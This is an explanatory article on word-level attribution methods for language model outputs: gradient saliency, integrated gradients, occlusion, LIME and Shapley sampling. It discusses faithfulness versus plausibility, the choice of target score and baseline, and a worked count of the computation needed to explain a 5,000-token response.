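# Word-level explanations of language model answers: what they cost and how far they match human reasoning

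## What a word-level explanation is and how it is judged

A word-level explanation gives each word of a prompt a score for how much that word influenced a language model's answer. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, which shows the prompt with a stronger colour behind higher-scoring words. The literature also uses the names input attribution, feature attribution, saliency and highlight explanations, more or less interchangeably.

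Such a map has mostly practical uses. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes a practitioner whose model has put an invented fact into a summary, and who needs to know whether it came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. Similarly, a safety researcher auditing a harmful response needs to know which part of the prompt triggered it. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution, adds bias detection. When a model translates "The doctor asked the nurse to help" into Italian, it has to choose genders, and a heat map can show which English words drove the choice. According to the same notes, the technique shows which inputs mattered but not how the model processed them.

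### One prompt and its heat map

In Nguyen's running example, the prompt is "Translate to French: The dog is black." and the model responds "Le chien est noir."

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words such as "dog" usually take one token and rare ones take several. In this example, every word is one token, and so is the final full stop. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. Gradient methods depend on embeddings because these numbers can change by tiny amounts, while a word can only be replaced by a different word.

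The model writes its response one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. So "Le" depends on the prompt alone, while "noir" depends on the prompt plus "Le chien est". Every token of the response is an output when it appears and an input from then on. The probability of the whole response, given the prompt $x$, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

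$$P(\text{Le chien est noir.} \mid x) = P(\text{Le} \mid x) \cdot P(\text{chien} \mid x, \text{Le}) \cdot P(\text{est} \mid x, \text{Le chien}) \cdot P(\text{noir} \mid x, \text{Le chien est}) \cdot P(\text{.} \mid x, \text{Le chien est noir})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Products of many small probabilities are awkward to work with, so people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the model gives the five tokens of "Le chien est noir." the probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 0.9 and 0.99, their product is about 0.75 and their log-probabilities add up to about −0.29. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely text.

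The methods described later use two operations, forward passes and backward passes, and researchers measure computation by counting them. A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. The model took five steps to write the response, one per token, but a single forward pass over the prompt and the finished response gives the probability of each of the five tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses this fact in its analysis of computation. A backward pass starts from one chosen output number and works back through that run to the embeddings. This gives the gradient, which shows how fast the chosen output number would change if any one number in an embedding changed slightly.

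The chosen number is the target score. It is usually the log-probability of one response token or of the whole response. An attribution score is then a number for how much one part of the input contributed to the target score, and a word-level explanation is a list of them, one per token. Here is what the list might look like for the single response token "noir", with values made up for the purpose:

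| Translate | to | French | : | The | dog | is | black | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Occlusion removes a word and measures the change in the target score. If these scores come from occlusion, the 3.0 under "black" means that removing the word lowers the log-probability of "noir" by 3, so the probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.045. "French" scores low because the response is already in French by the time the model reaches "noir". The colour is also concentrated on "black" in Nguyen's heat map for this token, which uses a gradient method and scores only the prompt.

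The −0.1 under "dog" is a signed score, and the minus sign means that the word made "noir" slightly less likely. Some methods keep only the size of an effect and drop the sign. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping it, because a useful map has to separate the words that support the response from those that make it less likely. Its example is a passage that names both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. The two names supply candidate answers, and the phrase "the author of the play" settles which role the question is about.

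### Three standards of quality

A heat map can be judged by its faithfulness, its plausibility or its utility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that much of the literature conflated these two, often without naming either. Researchers commonly measure a heat map's plausibility by comparing it with a human rationale, the words or passages a person marks as the reason for the answer. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility as a third standard, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a concrete goal, such as deciding correctly whether to accept a model's verdict.

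An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A program could look up each French word in a bilingual dictionary and colour its English partner. For "noir" it would colour "black", which readers would find plausible, but the program would never have run the model. Real methods can fail in nearly the same way. Bau Lab describes a 2018 test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and computed the maps again. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, produced similar maps before and after, so they could not have depended much on anything the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the case where this does most harm, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning.

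An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Nguyen applied integrated gradients, a gradient method, to the short answers that a model called OLMoE-1B-7B gave to 120 factual questions. On average, the question received 25% of the total attribution, the model's own earlier response tokens 29%, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that software puts around each turn of a conversation, and much of that went to the marker that opens the text. This marker has no content, but it acts as an "attention sink", a position that collects a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about. Its high score may therefore be accurate, since disturbing the marker could well disturb the answer, but nobody asked for the reasons behind an answer would mark it. These percentages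 come from one method applied to answers of at most 16 tokens, and there is no reason to expect the same split elsewhere.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a deliberately absurd system to show that explanations can be useful without being faithful. When the model's output is right, the system highlights random content words. When the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs, and make better decisions than they would without the system, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Any correlation between how good the highlights look and how often the model is right will produce some of this effect, so better user performance can't count as evidence of faithfulness.

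An explanation can also be faithful but of little use for a reader's purpose. Sun reports that highlighted tokens that scored high on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether a model had used the context it was given.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with correct answers or human labels, because an explanation has to work when the model is wrong too. In an example from Bau Lab, a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" where the grammar requires "is". A person marking the basis for the right verb would mark "key". If the nearer noun misled the model, a faithful map highlights "cabinets", and it is valuable because it differs from what a person would have marked.

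*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. A system designed to convince users has a different goal from a user who wants to find out whether the model is right. This seems to be a sound argument against optimising for plausibility, but it is a weaker argument against measuring it, since an explanation that nobody can connect with the answer is hard to use.

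Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that discards information, so for some inputs it must diverge from what the model did, and a single counterexample shows little about whether a method is good enough for a given task. Heat maps give each word one number, which presupposes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption from the literature without endorsing it. It fails whenever two words matter only together, so a prompt containing "not black" would be a problem.

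### From one class score to thousands of tokens

These methods were developed on image classifiers, where there was little question about what to explain. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed the gradient of one class's score at each pixel and drew its size as brightness, so bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. They called the computation "extremely quick" because it needed only one backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a more direct method called occlusion, which means covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output.

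Even then, what influenced a model could differ from what a person would point to. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in photographs and noticed that a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They had to extend the highlighted region to nearby areas of similar colour before it resembled the outline a person would draw. With that correction, the maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had not trained their network to locate anything, so the maps did contain information about position.

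Researchers next applied the method to text classifiers. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) still used the derivative of a class score, but took it with respect to the entries of word embeddings instead of pixels. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) shows the result on film reviews, where the model labels each review positive or negative and one backward pass gives every word a score. By 2019, when the workshop report *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* appeared, translation had become a natural use for such pictures, because a reader can follow the links between source words and translated words.

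A film review had one output to explain, but the translation "Le chien est noir." has five. Models that reason before they answer can have far more. They first write reasoning tokens, intermediate text that can run to thousands of tokens, and then a final answer that may be a single word. *OckBench* (2025) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the outputs of reasoning models grow about fivefold in length each year. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that methods that relate each generated token directly to the prompt miss the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, lists among the open difficulties what counts as the prediction, what counts as a feature (a token, a sentence or a whole document), and how much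 computation very large models require.

### The two complaints

The first complaint is that these explanations take too long to compute. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods explain one target token at a time. A response of $M$ tokens therefore needs $M$ explanations, each covering a context of length $N$, so the work grows with $M \cdot N$. They report that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain one response of 5,000 tokens, which makes it impractical for everyday use. Pan and colleagues offer a faster method of their own, so they benefit from the contrast. Their figure also assumes that each token is explained separately, which leaves open how much of the computation is unavoidable.

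The second complaint is that the highlighted words often don't match how people reason about an answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) refers to "noisy tokens" and replaces them with whole sentences that a person can understand. Sun also found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, most clearly for highlights made of paired phrases.

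A mismatch alone doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose the map for "noir" highlighted the colon and the word "Translate" but barely highlighted "black". The method may have produced bad scores for a model that relied on "black". Or the scores may be right, and the model relied on something odd. The annotators could be at fault if they marked the words they would have used themselves and the model reached the same answer in another workable way. Or perhaps the sentence "The dog is black" influenced the answer as a whole, rather than through any single word.

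## Choosing what to explain and computing the scores

The question "Why did the model write 'noir'?" has several possible meanings, and each one leads to a different heat map. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for language models have no fixed meaning until the analyst has stated five choices, which he calls an Attribution Contract:

- The score is the number to explain, such as the log-probability of "noir".
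- The fixed part is whatever keeps its real value throughout the calculation and cannot receive credit. It can be text, or an internal decision of the model.
- The output is the piece of the response that the score describes, which can be one token or the whole translation.
- The generation process is the way the model produces text. Most language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over several rounds, so they have no single next token to explain.
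- The eligible features are the parts of the text that can receive credit.

### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen computed three maps for the translation, using the same model and method. All three can be correct, because they differ in the output they explain or the text that can receive credit. In the first, the output was "noir" and all the earlier text was eligible for credit, including the response tokens "Le chien est". Most of the credit went to those three French words, which strongly influence what can follow them. In the second, he kept "Le chien est" in the model's input but allowed only the prompt to receive credit, and "black" received the most. The third map explained the whole translation, with only the prompt eligible, so it mixes the reasons for "chien" with the reasons for "noir".

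Whether response tokens can receive credit also matters outside toy examples. In Nguyen's measurement on OLMoE-1B-7B, the model's own response tokens received slightly more credit than the question. When he repeated the calculation with those tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and their top-five lists shared on average 56% of their tokens. So he could not have got the second ranking by deleting the response tokens from the first. The ranking changed because his method, integrated gradients, varies all the eligible text at once. With plain gradients or single-word occlusion, the prompt scores stay the same whether or not the response tokens are eligible.

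Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the common mistake of treating credit on the response tokens as evidence that the prompt did not matter. Suppose a practitioner makes a map for an invented fact in a summary, with all earlier text eligible, and finds most of the credit on the half-written summary and little on the source document. The map only shows which text helped to predict the next word, and the few words just before it nearly always help, so the practitioner can't conclude that the model made up the fact from its own words. To find out which part of the document led to the invention, the practitioner has to hold the summary so far fixed and let only the document receive credit. The source of the invention affects the repair, because an invention that came from the model's own words suggests changing how the model generates text, while one that came from the document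 suggests changing a passage there.

Holding the earlier response fixed also has a drawback. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is, and "chien" is there because the prompt contains "dog". A prompt-only map for "noir" leaves out this indirect influence because "chien" is held fixed. As Nguyen notes, the scores then add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier response tokens, which is less than its total contribution. When a model writes thousands of reasoning tokens before its answer, the prompt may well influence the answer mainly through those tokens.

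### Which number to explain

For each token in its vocabulary, a model first computes a raw number called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{\exp z_j}{\sum_k \exp z_k}$$

An analyst can explain the logit of "noir", its probability or its log-probability. In Nguyen's tests, these ranked the prompt tokens differently, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The logit of "noir" does not depend on competing words, whereas its log-probability also rises when "blanc" (white) becomes less likely. Plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for probability and log-probability, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $p$, which is the same for every input token. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because it adds up gradients from many points where $p$ takes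 different values.

A narrower target is the difference between two log-probabilities, such as that of "noir" minus that of "blanc". The map then explains why the model wrote one word rather than the other. Nguyen reports that Yin and Neubig found in 2022 that such contrasts gave different and more interpretable maps than explaining the chosen word alone.

The usual target for a whole response is the sum of its token log-probabilities. The open-source library Captum computes this sum for any response the user supplies (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents another library, recommends generating the response first and then passing it in as the target, so that the text being explained is fixed before scoring starts.

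### Gradient saliency and gradient times input

In the formulas below, $S$ is the target score, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of $S$ with respect to $e_i$. Miglani and colleagues explain that the gradient has to be taken with respect to embeddings because the step that looks them up has no useful gradient.

To compute gradient saliency, the analyst runs the model once over the prompt and the finished response, reads off the target score and makes one backward pass. This yields a gradient $g_i$ for every token, with as many numbers as the embedding. A heat map needs one number per token, so saliency takes the length of that list, its norm:

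$$\text{saliency}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$$

Some implementations sum the absolute values instead. Both methods remove the sign, so a high score means that the target score is highly sensitive to the token, whether the token raises or lowers it.

Gradient times input uses the same two passes but multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding:

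$$\text{gradient times input}_i = e_i \cdot g_i = \textstyle\sum_k e_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

For an invented embedding with only two numbers, (2, −1), and a gradient of (0.5, 0.3), the saliency is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.09} \approx 0.58$, and gradient times input is $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Gradient times input keeps its sign and has a more concrete meaning. It estimates how far the target score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the score changed at a constant rate. *ABLE* (2026) uses this method on multiple-choice questions, with one set of scores for each answer option, partly because it takes so little compute.

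The assumption of a constant rate is the weak point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both gradient methods give the input a score of zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. This is called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so increasing or decreasing it slightly does not change the output.

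Language models also saturate at the output, when they are almost certain of a token. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the size of the effect for a different problem, finding the training examples behind an output, but the algebra holds for any input:

$$\nabla \log p = (1 - p)\, \nabla \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The expression on the right contains the log-odds, whose gradient with respect to the logits does not shrink toward zero as the model becomes confident. The gradient of the log-probability equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.001 for one with probability 0.999.

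For a single response token, this factor is the same for every input token, so it makes the map fainter but doesn't change the ranking. When an analyst sums over a whole response, however, response tokens with a probability near 1 contribute almost nothing, and the map mostly explains the words the model was unsure about. Using log-odds as the target score removes the factor.

Models that reason before they answer are an extreme case. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) observes that the reasoning typically states the answer before the model reaches its final answer. By then the answer tokens are nearly certain, so there is little left for a gradient to measure. The paper scored attention heads, which are internal components of the model, by their importance for the answer tokens, once with the reasoning in the input and once without it.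 The two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.12 across four models. The paper did not test words, but the cause lies in the target score, so gradients for words probably suffer as well.

*GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering model behaviour, mentions instability as a second weakness of plain gradients. It describes a remedy called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the gradients. This can stabilise the map, but it does little for saturation if the score is flat all around the real input.

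### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gets around flat regions by measuring the gradient along a whole path. The analyst picks a neutral input, usually called the baseline, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input. With $e'$ for the neutral embeddings and $e$ for the real ones, the score of token $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \alpha\,(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

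In practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (e_i - e_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}$$

Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. In the one-input example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

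The scores also satisfy an identity called completeness, which says that they add up to the difference in the target score between the real input and the neutral one:

$$\textstyle\sum_i \text{IG}_i = S(e) - S(e')$$

For example, if the log-probability of "noir" were −0.1 for the real text and −12.1 for the neutral text (invented numbers), the scores of all the tokens would have to sum to 12. The analyst can therefore check the scores by adding them up. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend adding points if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system, where most of the credit for German "und" went to "and", and most of the credit for "Morgen" went to "morning".

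Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients from axioms because they did not trust experiments to choose between methods. In every test they could think of, a bad result could come from the model, the attribution method or the artificial test inputs. They therefore listed properties that any method should have. Sensitivity requires that if changing one input alone changes the prediction, that input receives some credit. Plain gradients fail this in the one-input example. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same scores. They then proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. These are good reasons to prefer integrated gradients to an arbitrary formula, but the axioms don't help choose the neutral input.

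Completeness also requires the target score to change smoothly along the path, and mixture-of-experts models violate that requirement. Their layers contain many blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the embeddings move along the path, the router switches experts, which makes the score jump in a way the gradients don't capture. In Nguyen's tests on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, adding points didn't solve the problem by itself. The median discrepancy was 56% of the score change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When he fixed the router's selection to the experts it had picked for the real input, the discrepancy fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. The rankings still did better than random ones in his deletion tests, so the scores may be more reliable for ranking words than for measuring how much each one contributes.

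Choosing the neutral input is harder for text than for images, because a black image is a real image with nothing in it, while no sentence is empty in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding made entirely of zeros. They admitted that it isn't a valid input but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding naturally represents a word with no importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary left-to-right models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model in that paper learned a "mask" token that stands for a missing word, and the paper uses this token as the neutral input.

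Even when a model has several special tokens, they behave differently as neutral inputs. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared inputs made up only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens, because a neutral input should produce an output near zero. With 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for the mask and 0.69 for padding. With one token, neither output was close to zero (1.36 and 1.40). Ordinary left-to-right models have no mask token, so an analyst using one has to report the chosen neutral input as part of the result.

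### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. The analyst computes the target score for the complete prompt $x$, removes word $i$, and computes the score again:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

The table shows a worked example for three words of the translation prompt, using invented numbers. The middle columns contain the probability of each response token.

| Prompt | Le | chien | est | noir | . | Log-probability of the response | Score of the removed word |
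|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.29 | |
| Without "black" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.045 | 0.99 | −3.29 | 3.0 |
| Without "dog" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −4.31 | 4.0 |
| Without "French" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.99 | −2.85 | 2.6 |

The score for "black" is −0.29 minus −3.29, which is 3.0, and all of it comes from the column for "noir". "French" gets most of its 2.6 from the first response token, because the model is much less likely to start with "Le" without that word in the prompt. "French" adds only 0.3 to the log-probability of "noir". "Dog" has the highest score for the response as a whole, although it makes "noir" slightly less likely. A word can therefore have a positive score in the map for the whole response and a negative score in the map for one token.

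The response stays the same in every row, and the model only rescores it. Nguyen points out that having the model write a new translation after each removal would show how the output changes, rather than what supported the output that the user received.

### What to put in place of a removed word

An analyst can remove a word in several ways, and the scores depend on the choice. Deleting "black" leaves "The dog is.", which is not a complete sentence. The analyst can instead replace the word with a special "unknown" token, an embedding of zeros or another real word. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting "black" gives it a score of 3.0 for "noir". Replacing it with "white" might lower the probability of "noir" from 0.90 to 0.0005, for a score of 7.5, while replacing it with "dark" might lower the probability only to 0.60, for a score of 0.4. These two scores differ because the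 first measures the effect of "black" compared with "white", while the second compares it with a near-synonym.

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) points out that deleting a word or replacing it with the "unknown" token can make the text ungrammatical. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, report a similar concern from the literature that a model may react to corrupted text in ways that have little to do with how it handled the original. Part of a word's score may then reflect the model's response to an ungrammatical sentence.

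There is some evidence that this happens. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) tested sentiment classifiers and found that replacing words with zeros gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". Averaging the effect over many plausible replacements gave those tokens low scores. Averaging also identified words with an opposing effect, such as "bit", which softens "disappointing". The resulting maps look more sensible to a reader, but they may not be more faithful to the classifier, which could in principle rely on punctuation. ReAGent, a method for language models that write text, also replaces each token with plausible alternatives. Huang and Chan note that ReAGent needs a second model to propose these alternatives, which adds computation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only when they use the same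 kind of replacement.

Miglani and colleagues let the user choose the replacements. In their example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and the response lists his hobbies. Changing only the token "Palm" would produce a city that doesn't exist. The user can instead treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and swap it for "Seattle", or draw replacements at random from a list. With such units, "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for "golfing" and −0.88 for "hiking". Choosing the replacements keeps the sentence natural, but it also means the user decides in advance which comparisons are interesting.

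### Redundant words and random subsets

Removing one word at a time fails when several words carry the same information. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that contains "publishing", "publish" and "book". If any one of them is removed, the model can infer it from the other two, so the response stays likely and all three get low scores. In "Write a story about a doctor and his patient", "doctor" and "patient" get low scores for the same reason, and single-word removal picks out "his" as the most important word. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing each word on its own, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the story had little to do with a doctor or a patient.

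Reasoning tokens create the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the reasoning stays fixed and already states the final answer, removing a word from the question hardly changes the answer's probability.

Chang and colleagues respond by looking for a group of words to remove together. For a chosen group size $k$, they look for the group $R$ whose removal lowers the probability of the response $y$ the most:

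$$\max_{|R| = k}\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus R})$$

Trying every group of $k$ tokens would take far too long for a long prompt, so the search starts with the $k$ tokens that have the largest gradients. It then repeatedly swaps one token in the group for one outside it and keeps the swap if the response becomes less likely.

They compared the two approaches on news texts by removing the three top-ranked tokens. With LLaMA-2, the response kept on average 91% of its original probability when single-word scores chose the tokens, compared with 94% for random tokens and 60% for the group search. With Vicuna, the gap between single-word scores and the group search was much smaller, 38% against 32%. The group search was bound to do well because it directly minimises the measure used in this comparison. The more informative results are that single-word occlusion did barely better than random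 choice on LLaMA-2, and that redundancy seems to matter much less for some models than for others.

Shapley sampling and LIME also remove words in combination, by repeatedly occluding random subsets. In Shapley sampling, the software starts from a prompt with every word replaced and restores the words one at a time in a random order. It credits each word with the change in the target score when that word is restored, then averages the credit over many random orders. LIME removes random sets of words, records the target score for each altered prompt, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which words are present. It gives more weight to prompts closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores. Admoni and colleagues used 500 altered prompts for each LIME explanation.

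A two-word example shows a benefit and a limit of Shapley sampling. Suppose that either word alone is enough to raise the target score from 0 to 1. Occlusion gives each word a score of 0, because the other is still there. Shapley sampling gives each 0.5, because each comes first in half of the orders. Now suppose that the score rises only when both words are present. Shapley sampling again gives each word 0.5, so its scores are the same whether either word is enough or both are required. Occlusion gives each word a score of 1 in the second case, which distinguishes it from the first, but those scores add up to twice the actual effect.

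Integrated gradients can divide the credit in yet another way. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller along the whole path, while the Shapley approach splits the credit equally. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

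Subset methods can also produce surprising scores. Miglani and colleagues asked a model whether a favourable film review was positive or negative, and put four labelled example reviews in the prompt. All four examples got negative Shapley scores for the answer "Positive". The most negative score, −0.28, went to "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which was labelled "Positive". Miglani and colleagues compared against a prompt with no examples, so the negative scores mean that the model was more confident without the examples, not that it misunderstood that review.

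Methods often disagree in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Admoni and colleagues found another sign of disagreement when they trained Llama models to write explanations that relied on the same prompt words as the answer. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, but not between LIME scores and integrated-gradients scores. It therefore makes sense to compute a second map with a different method before attributing an odd map to the model.

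### What access each method needs

Gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients all need the model's weights, because they run a backward pass through every layer. They therefore can't be used on models available only through a company's interface, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* points out.

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling work without access to the model's weights if the analyst can get log-probabilities. The interface must return them for text the analyst supplies, not just for text the model generates, because the analyst must rescore the original response under every altered prompt.

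An analyst who can see only the model's text has to send altered prompts and compare the new responses with the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) works in this setting. The target score is then a measure of similarity between two texts, such as the share of words in common, instead of the log-probability. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* distinguishes attribution from asking the model which words mattered, because the model's own explanations justify an output without isolating the inputs that influenced it.

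Comparing texts is much less sensitive than comparing probabilities. If the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, two responses to the same prompt can differ, and the analyst has to separate that variation from the effect of the missing word. If the software always picks the most likely word, small effects don't show up in the text. In the invented table, removing "French" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.90 to 0.67, but "noir" is still the most likely word at that point, so the text would not show the change.

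## Working out the cost for a long response

An analyst can estimate in advance how much compute a heat map needs by counting how many times the method runs the model. Suppose the prompt has $n$ tokens, the response has $m$ tokens, and integrated gradients uses $k$ points between the neutral input and the real one. The response already exists and stays fixed, so the model only has to score it.

### Counting the passes

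A saliency map for the whole response takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the response's length, because the tokens' log-probabilities are summed into a single target score.

Making a separate map for each of the $m$ response tokens takes $m$ backward passes, because each token has its own target score. All of them can use a single forward pass if the software keeps that pass's intermediate results.

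Integrated gradients repeats this work at $k$ points, so one map for the whole response takes $k$ backward passes, and a separate map for each of the $m$ response tokens takes $k \cdot m$ in total.

Sometimes the analyst computes separate maps only to average them afterwards. With integrated gradients this wastes nearly all of the work. If $S_t$ is the log-probability of response token $t$, then

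$$\text{IG}_i\Big(\textstyle\sum_t S_t\Big) = \textstyle\sum_t \text{IG}_i(S_t)$$

because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The average of the $m$ maps is the whole-response map divided by $m$, so $k$ backward passes give the same result as $k \cdot m$. This holds as long as every map uses the same neutral input and the same points, and nobody drops the signs or rescales the maps before averaging them.

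The shortcut also works for gradient times input, but not for saliency, which uses the length of each gradient. Suppose the gradient for "black" is (1, 0) when the target is "chien" and (−1, 0) when it is "noir". Each gradient has length 1, so the average saliency is 1, but the summed gradient is (0, 0), which has length 0. Computing the average saliency therefore takes $m$ backward passes.

Occlusion takes $n + 1$ forward passes, one for the complete prompt and one for each removed token. Each pass scores all $m$ response tokens. If the software saves the $m$ log-probabilities instead of only their sum, the same passes also produce a separate map for every response token. In the translation example, a single run without "black" gave its effect on both "noir" and the whole sentence. Gradient methods need $m$ times as many backward passes for the separate maps as for one map of the whole response.

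If response tokens can also receive credit, the analyst has to remove each one except the last, which has no tokens after it, and rescore the tokens that follow. This adds $m - 1$ passes, for a total of $n + m$.

Methods that remove random subsets require a different calculation. With LIME, the analyst chooses the number of altered prompts, so Admoni and colleagues' 500 prompts take about 500 forward passes regardless of prompt length. Individual scores are harder to estimate when there are fewer altered prompts than tokens. Shapley sampling takes about $n$ passes for every random order, so 10 orders take about $10n$.

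If the analyst sees only the model's text, the model has to write a new response for each of the $n$ altered prompts, or $n + 1$ responses including the original.

### A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 5,000

The table shows the counts for $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 5{,}000$ and $k = 20$. This value of $k$ is the lowest number of points that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient. The last column multiplies the number of passes by the 6,000 tokens of the full text. For the gradient methods, it counts only the backward passes.

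| Method | Formula | Count | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient of the summed log-probability | $1$ | 1 backward pass | 6,000 |
| A separate gradient for each response token | $m$ | 5,000 backward passes | 30 million |
| Integrated gradients for the summed log-probability | $k$ | 20 backward passes | 120,000 |
| Integrated gradients for each response token | $k \cdot m$ | 100,000 backward passes | 600 million |
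| Occlusion of every prompt token | $n + 1$ | 1,001 forward passes | 6 million |
| Occlusion of every prompt and response token | $n + m$ | 6,000 forward passes | 36 million |
| Occlusion of every prompt token, with text only | $n + 1$ responses | about 5 million generated tokens | 6 million |

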